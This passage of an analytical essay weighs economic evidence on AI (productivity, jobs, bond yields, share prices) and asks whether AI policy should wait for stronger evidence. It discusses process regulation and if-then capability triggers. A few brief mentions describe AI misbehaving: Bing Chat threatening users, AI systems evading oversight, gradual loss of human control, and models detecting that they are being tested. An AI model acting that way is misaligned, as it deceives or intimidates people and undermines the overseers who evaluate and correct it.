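Demand for data centres has also pushed up prices. Carollo and colleagues find that it has so far made memory chips and other inputs expensive enough to raise overall inflation. This is unexpected because, if machines took over a lot of work cheaply, many things should eventually cost less.

### Productivity

If AI were letting people produce far more, output per hour should show it. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, but one good quarter is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%, which implies an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. Furman calculates that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1%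 a year since the end of 2019, so the past year was ordinary.

Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the newsletter writer aleximas (2026) at first saw no effect in the national figures, but changed position in March after a large upward revision and now sees signs of gains from AI. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Mihov sees no AI miracle. He estimates that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using workers and equipment more efficiently, and that this efficiency has fallen in 2026.

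Industry data support the more cautious view. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity pickup since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have tended to see faster growth, but this explains little of the national pickup. Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

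*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, found that AI use at American firms was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger gains than could be measured. This may help explain why so much use has had so little effect. According to Furman, most firms have not yet adopted AI on any scale, some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. If he is right, national productivity could rise a good deal even if the models never improved again. But because his theory predicts poor figures before good ones, it can be used to explain away poor figures for a long time. It would be more convincing if it included a date by which productivity should rise.

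### "We Must Act Now"

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, was for years the best-known academic sceptic of large economic effects from AI. In a 2024 article quoted in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), he wrote that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI. He expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to efficiency growth over a decade.

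By July 2026 he was telling Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within ten years. In late 2024 his figure had been about 5%, including jobs in which AI would only assist. Recent advances had made him worry more about near-term disruption, but they had not made him an enthusiast. He had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless". These views are consistent, because a technology can displace many workers without making the economy much richer.

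That month Acemoglu signed "We Must Act Now", the open letter from economists on AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Brynjolfsson organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed. Acemoglu's and Brynjolfsson's names both appear on the letter, although Brynjolfsson had earlier said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

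The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. The change could bring risks such as large-scale job displacement, along with major gains in living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

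The statement does not mention extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe. People who fear catastrophe would accept its first point, but someone who finds those fears absurd could also sign it, so the signatures are not evidence of what economists think about existential risk. The signatories also do not claim that disruption has already begun. Korinek compared the situation to driving in fog, and they are asking for preparation because of what AI may become.

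Economists still disagree about whether AI will cause mass job loss. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Furman's favoured forecast is that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. An increase to 2.5% would be very good for living standards, but it would be an ordinary boom.

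So far, the evidence favours sceptics of the boldest short-term predictions. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. More than a year later, unemployment is lower than when he said it. The period he gave has years left, and the American data show the most strain in entry-level work, but nothing in the national figures yet suggests that unemployment will reach 10%.

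### Whether any of this counts as disruption

Hanson did not say what rate of job displacement he would treat as an omen. The employment shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed jobs has been rising, but a count of displaced workers would miss most of it, because most of these young people were never hired. Anyone using his test would need to count hiring as well as job losses.

Growth figures provide no stronger evidence of disruption. The American economy is growing far more slowly than the 15% a year that would have shifted the sceptics' views in the 2023 forecasting exercise, and a gain of 0.6% of GDP from the AI boom is smaller than many ordinary forecasting errors.

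DeBoer's thresholds are the most precise, and the figures are far from those too. Unemployment of 18% would mean more than 30 million Americans out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November. An occupational category losing half its jobs would be a fall more than four times as large as the 11% drop among young workers in exposed occupations, and it would have to reach workers of every age. Thresholds that high can miss large job losses. Suppose AI displaced all at once the 10% of American workers that Acemoglu expects it to displace over a decade, and none of them found another job or stopped looking. Unemployment would rise to about 14%, and deBoer would still win on that measure.

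## Interest rates and share prices as a test

Employment and output figures measure what has already happened, so they are less useful if AI could become dangerous before it disrupts the economy. Share and bond prices depend on what investors expect those assets to pay years from now. If enough investors expected AI to remake the economy or kill everyone, prices should move well before the jobs figures do. Anyone who wants economic evidence first can therefore look for it in these prices without waiting for disruption.

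### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks people who expect an AI catastrophe whether they are shorting the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price has fallen. Companies would pay no dividends after human extinction, so someone who expects extinction should think shares are overpriced. If she still keeps her pension in an ordinary share fund, she may not fully believe her own prediction.

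Whether someone buys shares would be a fair test of their beliefs if they thought extinction was certain, but most worried people don't. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 30% chance that it multiplies a company's profits by ten, and a 60% chance that nothing much changes. The shares are then worth about 3.6 times what they would be worth without AI (0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 1), so she should buy them. If she stopped fearing extinction and moved that 10% to "nothing much changes", the figure would be 3.7, so she values the shares less than 3% lower because of her fear.

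Share prices are therefore a poor gauge of extinction risk, and they may not be a good gauge of an AI boom either. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that faster growth would raise future profits but would also raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce what a future profit is worth today. The paper proposes watching interest rates instead.

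### Why a boom and an extinction should both raise rates

The three economists had first made the argument in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the essay despite Cowen's "third law" that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be either rich or dead next year have little reason to save. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings.

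Economists express this in a standard formula, the Ramsey rule. With the risk of death written as a separate term, it is:

r = δ + m + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, and δ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. m is the yearly risk of death, in this case everyone's death at once, and g is expected yearly growth. σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When σ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the benefit they get from an extra dollar.

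Each term is compensation a lender needs. If there is a 2% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, she wants an interest rate about 2 percentage points higher. If σ is 1 and she will be 30% richer next year, a dollar then will be worth only 1/1.3 as much to her as a dollar now, so she wants a rate about 30 percentage points higher. The table uses an impatience of 1% and a σ of 1, as in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's essay.

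| Expectation | Impatience | Extinction risk | σ × growth | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary growth of 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, 2% yearly extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Growth of 4%, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 4% | 5% |

The last two rows have the same rate, so a real rate of 5% would not show whether investors feared extinction or expected a boom. At best, the rate measures how much people expect AI to matter.

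Long-term bonds make the test forward-looking, because a 30-year rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over the period. If investors were sure that explosive growth would start in twenty years, the 30-year rate would already be about 12%, the average of twenty years at 3% and ten at 31%.

### The evidence and the conclusion in 2023

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and real interest rates go together, using bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada whose payments rise with inflation. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The evidence is thinner than the number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. The academic version of November 2023 added professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries and found a similar link. None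 of these data come from economies growing at close to 30%, so applying them to explosive growth is a large extrapolation.

They found almost no research on how existential risk affects interest rates, so they looked at how people respond to news about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results make it plausible that people who expect to die sooner save less, but they are a weaker guide to how millions of savers would respond to a danger whose existence experts dispute.

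The economists then calculated the interest rates that forecasts of AI would imply. The main forecast came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, rising to 4% in each year after 2036. The economists assumed a 15% chance that such an AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. Their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. A 50% chance of its arrival within ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, added 6.5 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance within five years added 13.

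The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years and did not think it especially likely even within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money. This conclusion was about the markets of early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

In the model, the interest rate depends mainly on the yearly chance that AI brings either great abundance or human extinction, a chance that continues for three decades. Which of the two happens hardly affects the rate. Increasing the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0 to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3%, because an extra dollar is worth almost as little to someone living in great abundance as to someone who is dead.

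A temporary risk would affect interest rates much less. Suppose investors saw a 20% chance of extinction over the next ten years and none after that. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worth 20% less to them, but this would add only about 0.7 percentage points to its yearly rate. The 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 that Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2021 would add about 0.1 points. The test can count against the boldest forecasts, but a risk that most people would find appalling could change bond prices too little to be noticed.

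### Who would place the bet

A price reflects only what traders think about, and most bond traders probably have no view on whether AI could escape control. Chow and colleagues reply that a few well-informed traders can be enough. In 1954, after the announcement of American hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the shares of lithium producers had soared while those of companies producing other candidate metals had not. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium. But those investors could hope for a profit within months, whereas a fund manager who bets on what AI will do in the 2040s may lose her clients long before the bet pays off.

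Investors also lack a direct way to bet on the question. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Halperin said that he periodically looks for a large, long-term market on advanced AI and never finds one. The best he knew of was a bet on whether an AI would pass a demanding conversation test by 2030. And calm bond prices shouldn't count as separate evidence if traders judge AI mainly by its effect on jobs and profits so far, because economic statistics already cover that effect.

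A more obvious difficulty is that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Chow and colleagues answer that a worried investor can short long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and take her profit when other investors become worried too. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of the longest inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who forecast a slow takeoff, has said he made such a bet. The bet fails if AI takes over so abruptly that prices never adjust, which the economists note would require something like Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff. It would also be a poor bet if other investors became worried only a month before the end, because she would have little time to enjoy the money.

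Their other suggestion avoids this problem. If you think there is an even chance that everyone will be dead next year, an interest-free loan of $10 costs you only $5 on average, so you should borrow and spend. A philanthropist could borrow to pay for safety research. This advice is sensible for the person who follows it, but it has little effect on interest rates. If a million worried people each spent $50,000 of their savings, they would withdraw $50 billion, about 0.3% of the $17 trillion of American government bonds that private investors held at the time. Rates would respond only if the worry spread to people who own a large share of the world's wealth, so they could stay low even if a well-informed minority were very frightened.

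The expectation of some catastrophes should even push interest rates down, because people tend to save more for a disaster they might survive, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. An existential catastrophe could be such a disaster, since it need not kill anybody. If people expected to live on in a world run by AI, with no wages and little influence, many would want to own as much as they could beforehand. Share prices could also stay high during a gradual loss of control. Companies that handed more and more decisions to AI could report rising earnings for years before their owners found that they were no longer in control.

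Interest rates also respond to government deficits, ageing populations, wars and central banks. Chow and colleagues think growth of 30% would outweigh all of these, and they are surely right, but the tenth of a point from Carlsmith's estimate would be too small to distinguish from them. AI could also make the real rate harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) argues that AI will make some things much cheaper for the people who use it and not for others, so people will face different inflation rates and therefore different real rates.

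### Bond yields when new models come out

A direct way to test the theory is to see how bond yields move when investors learn something about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. If faster AI progress leads investors to expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

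Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases according to whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. The change around the other 13 was too small to distinguish from chance.

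Thirty events is a small sample, and the result depends somewhat on the method. For all releases together, the result is statistically significant with a window of 15 trading days on either side, but not with a window of 30. No single release accounts for the pattern among the 17, though dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

In the simplest model, falling yields mean either that investors expect slower growth or that they think extinction and extreme abundance have become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, over the 30 releases combined, expected annual growth would have had to fall by about 1.5 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. Investors are unlikely to have drawn either conclusion from seeing AI improve faster than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions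 implausible.

They discuss several other explanations. One, from a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, is that AI may enrich shareholders but make workers fear for their wages and put more into safe bonds. Alternatively, the newly rich may save most of their gains. Faster growth may also make the American government more likely to repay its debts, although the cost of insuring against a default hardly moved, which counts against this. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI takes over their work, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16%. Since one economist can reasonably derive a rise from one set of assumptions and a fall from another, AI progress does not determine the direction of interest rates as simply as the 2023 essay made it seem.

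A second study had a similar result. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tried to explain why the natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three days around each of 26 AI releases, the rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total, depending on how they estimated it. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise and news about monetary policy for none, so they call the rise a puzzle. Their study is a useful check on Andrews and Farboodi's method but not independent confirmation, because it uses mostly the same dates and the same market.

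These results weaken the inference that low rates mean investors dismiss transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take it seriously, because bonds unrelated to AI companies move when a new model comes out. The theory could still hold in the extreme case, since investors who became convinced that growth was about to reach 30% would have little reason to save, however they reacted to GPT-4.

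### Rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen since the essay appeared. The American ten-year rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year rate rose from 1.6% to 2.75% by the end of March 2026. This 1.15-point increase is close to the 1.1 points that the 2023 model gave for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Someone who believes in short timelines could say that investors are starting to agree. Anyone who shorted the longest inflation-linked bonds on that theory would have gained roughly 23% before costs.

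The natural rate would probably have risen for other reasons. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, partly before ChatGPT existed. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year rates since February 2026 is mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it. But *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes three models in which expectations about short-term rates, which central banks largely control, account for much of the year's increase. In late November, yields were rising as investors anticipated rate increases by the American and European central banks (Morningstar, *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise*, 2026).

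AI may be raising interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin says that technology companies are probably already pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. A rising real rate could therefore reflect a construction boom, so it is a noisier measure of investors' beliefs about AI than it was in 2023.

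Halperin still thinks rates rule out the most dramatic forecasts. He described 2.75% as the highest 30-year rate in 20 to 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs common in San Francisco about how soon AI will transform the economy. He calls this a "simple gut check" on forecasts of 10% or 30% growth, and accepts that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, also compares the present with the productivity boom of the 1990s, and argues that real rates are lower than they would be if another sustained boom were coming.

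The current version of the paper (June 2026) keeps the central claim that expected growth and existential risk both raise rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it also allows that greater uncertainty about the future could lower rates by making people save more. An appendix lists models in which faster growth from AI leaves rates flat or falling, including a group in which growth brings new kinds of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI merely gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to them. But they might value that dollar more than they do now if AI produced a treatment for ageing, and would save to buy it.

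### Share prices and the investment boom

Companies building AI have been much bolder than bond investors. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the capital spending of the largest American technology firms, together with industry forecasts, that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain. The spending is evidence that these firms expect strong demand, since a company that buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips loses heavily if demand doesn't appear. But a firm may also build because it fears falling behind a rival, and it can profit by taking customers from other companies even if the economy doesn't grow faster. Fear of extinction gives a firm no reason to build data centres, so this spending, like share prices, mostly reflects the expected benefits of AI rather than the risk of extinction.

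Share prices don't follow AI news closely either. Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction around model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use. Investors may have anticipated the releases, or good news for one AI company may have been bad news for others.

If AI fails to deliver the profits investors are counting on, share prices could crash, and companies that borrowed to build data centres might struggle to repay their lenders. A crash would be better evidence about profits than about danger, though many people would take it as proof that the talk of catastrophe had been hype as well. Competition could drive the price of AI services down to almost nothing while the systems kept improving. Shareholders would then lose their money, and the models would be as hard to control as before. A crash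 could still reduce the risk for a time if laboratories could no longer borrow enough to train larger models.

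## Whether policy should wait for the evidence

Waiting for better evidence about AI is also a policy choice, because companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime. AI's abilities improve from month to month, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and evidence of AI's harms is slow to emerge. Policymakers who act too early may commit themselves to measures that fail or do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

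Some early AI rules are already outdated. Several governments place extra requirements on AI models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, so a rule that counts only training can miss a very capable system. A legislature that had waited two years could have written a better rule, but it would have had no rule during that time.

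### The case for a high standard of evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and other very large harms. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" (Lofgren and Newsom are both quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

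The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should inform all AI policy, but that only "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the pack. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or exact model to work from, so their estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable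 people can reject. On this view, the government needs a much stronger justification to require developers to get a licence than to fund defences against AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. It cites the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

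Neither author wants to wait for economic warning signs, since an attacker can use AI without the slow adoption that they expect to delay its effects on jobs. They would prepare now by strengthening society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and finding security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Their weakness, as the authors admit, is that they need many agencies to work well together, and the American government doesn't have a reputation for such coordination.

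### Why the available evidence is lopsided

A high standard of evidence favours the risks that are easiest to study. Casper and colleagues give the example of bias in language models. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a group of people and train it to stop, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are much harder to detect.

Past experience can also mislead when a failure has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. Engineers had neglected safety warnings partly because of that good record. Companies also hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

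A government that acted only on strong evidence would probably deal with employment before loss of control, even if loss of control were the greater danger. Statisticians have counted jobs for generations, economists have studied how earlier machines affected workers, and ministers receive monthly employment figures that they know how to interpret. No agency publishes a monthly figure for attempts by AI systems to evade oversight.

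Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print both beside a passage from Lofgren's letter and invite readers to guess who said what. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article Bommasani co-wrote did not list the industry ties of five of its authors. A note added in October of that year acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

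The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to ask who profits from a delay, but it doesn't show that any particular call for evidence is dishonest. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. Direct evidence that AI could cause human extinction is thin, and many people who point this out have no commercial interest in AI.

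### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think governments can act before the evidence is strong if they start with rules that produce more of it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the labels sooner.

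They list 15 goals of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks and let independent experts do the same, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. Registration would apply even to models that a company kept for its own use, which leave almost no trace in economic statistics. By the authors' own count, the European Union had adopted at least part of 14 of the 15 goals by February 2025, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

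Without rules requiring them to document risks, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help persuade a jury to find against the company. If every developer has to document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a court can compare its precautions with those of other companies.

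Casper and colleagues argue that the paperwork would burden companies much less than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This answers the concern about burden well for those companies, but less well for a small competitor without a compliance department. A threshold based on cost or computing power would exempt most small firms. Such thresholds are crude, but when the rule only requires reports, a bad threshold mainly means that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

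Others worry that reports would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but say lawmakers would first have to find the new information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their answer assumes that lawmakers would read the evidence fairly, but an alarming report with no context could still produce a bad law.

California has since tried something close to this approach. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

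### A simple model of waiting

How long a government should wait depends partly on what happens if it guesses wrong. In a simple model, acting now costs *c*. A government that waits pays *c* only if a warning appears, which has probability *s*. But there is also a probability *m* that a catastrophe comes without a usable warning, in which case the government loses *L*. If action always works, the expected costs are:

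Acting now: c

Waiting: s × c + m × L

Acting now is therefore better when m × L is greater than (1 − s) × c. The left side is the expected loss from a catastrophe that nobody sees coming in time, and the right side is the expected saving from never having to act.

Suppose that acting means a loss of 1, the catastrophe means a loss of 200, and a warning has a 30% chance of appearing. Acting now is better if *m* is above 0.7 ÷ 200, or 0.35%. The sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise would fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The median sceptic put the whole risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, so *m* can be no higher than that. The median worried participant put it at 20%, and would favour acting now if even a fiftieth of that risk came without usable warning. Hanson would expect *m* to be tiny, because he thinks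 AI's problems will show while they are still small.

A warning is usable only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a law takes two years to pass and the warning comes six months before the catastrophe, the catastrophe belongs under *m*.

The model so far treats action as certain to work and harmless apart from its cost. Let *e* be the chance that it works, and let *a* be the chance that it causes an equally bad catastrophe of its own. If action works as well after a warning as before one, acting now is better when:

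e × m × L > (1 − s) × (c + a × L)

| Assumptions | Acting now is better if *m* is above |
| --- | --- |
| Action costs 1, catastrophe costs 200, action always works | 0.35% |
| Action costs a hundredth as much | 0.0035% |
| Catastrophe is a hundred times worse | 0.0035% |
| Action works a quarter of the time | 1.4% |
| Action works a quarter of the time and has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe | 2.8% |

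The second row helps explain the appeal of process regulation. A reporting rule that costs very little is worth having even if the danger is remote, provided it works. Better monitoring could be worth far more. With the figures in the first row and an *m* of 1%, waiting has an expected cost of 2.3. If monitoring gave usable warning of half the catastrophes that would otherwise come as a surprise, the expected cost would fall to about 1.3. A government should therefore be willing to pay almost as much for that monitoring as for the action.

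The third row shows the model's worst problem. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make *L* so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such calculations tend to lead to absurd conclusions. But as *L* grows, *c* stops mattering and *a* matters more. In the last row, even an unlimited *L* would lower the threshold only to 1.4%, because an action that might itself cause a catastrophe has to remove more risk than it adds.

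Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely, which is a serious difficulty for drastic measures. A flaw in one model would spread to everything built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and a single theft could defeat the whole policy. Only researchers inside those companies could study the models closely. Supporters of such restrictions need to argue that the restrictions would remove more danger than they add, not merely that extinction would be very bad.

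Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that nobody knows *m*, *e* or *a*. They would be right, but a government that does nothing is still acting as though *m* were below the threshold, even if it refuses to estimate these values.

### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the related problem of whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it and development would destroy it for good. They showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

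For example, a dam in a valley might be worth 100, while the untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 40 or 140. The valley is worth 90 on average, so building the dam now seems better. But suppose people will learn the valley's true value in a year. If they wait, they can keep a valley worth 140 or replace one worth 40 with a dam worth 100, for an average of 120. Waiting is better as long as a year's delay costs less than 20.

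In this example, waiting means not building. Anyone who uses the argument to delay AI regulation has to show that regulation is harder to reverse than whatever AI companies are doing. Some of what they do can't be reversed, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall every copy. A law can be hard to repeal too, particularly if it gives officials new powers, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear a permanent expansion of government control over research. But their example of encryption shows that governments can withdraw restrictions, even if it takes years. Extinction would be permanent, so the argument supports more caution about AI than about ordinary laws.

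The argument for delaying irreversible decisions supports a halt to AI development less clearly if people learn mainly by building AI. When the decision is whether to flood a valley for a dam, people can learn the valley's value without building the dam. But researchers may never find out how to control advanced AI without having some to study. A long halt could leave time for a better decision but also prevent people from learning enough to make it.

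*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should keep their own options open by building the expertise and institutions to govern transformative AI before it exists, because that work may take years and transformative AI might arrive within ten. Hiring inspectors who turn out to be unnecessary wastes some money, but a government can dismiss them later, whereas it can't hire and train them in a week if it suddenly needs them.

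### Triggers

A government that doesn't want to act on a forecast can decide in advance what observation would make it act. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky set out a version of this called the "if-then commitment". If an AI model can do a certain dangerous thing, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if they are not. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide an untrained person through making a weapon of mass destruction, it would protect the model against theft and misuse before releasing it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can support the same commitment, because a sceptic who thinks it is fifty years away expects to give up very little by agreeing.

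Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with thresholds of this sort. Several developers released models with additional safeguards that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. That is a much lower bar for action than proof of danger. But the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Evidence that they reduce risk in practice is limited, and most are still voluntary, so a company can move a threshold as its models approach it.

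Economic triggers have existed for much longer. American states pay unemployment benefits for extra weeks once the unemployment rate passes a set level. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. A similar rule for AI could use the gap between young workers in occupations exposed to AI and those in other jobs, which had reached 19% by June 2026. If the gap stayed above 30% for two quarters, the government would extend unemployment insurance and pay for retraining.

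That would be a reasonable rule because the response fits the harm the figure measures. A law that halted the training of large models at the same threshold would be much harder to defend. An ordinary recession might trigger it, but an uncontrollable system that nobody had released would not. Even if AI were the cause, the figures would not show which company had to do what. Sahm's signal appeared in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. A false alarm like that is tolerable when the response is a cheque to households, but not when it shuts down an industry.

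People who worry about catastrophe therefore usually prefer capability triggers. A company can test a particular model for a particular dangerous ability before releasing it, and it is clear who must respond to the result. The main weakness is the test, since a model may detect that it is being tested and the company running the test often loses money if the model fails.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

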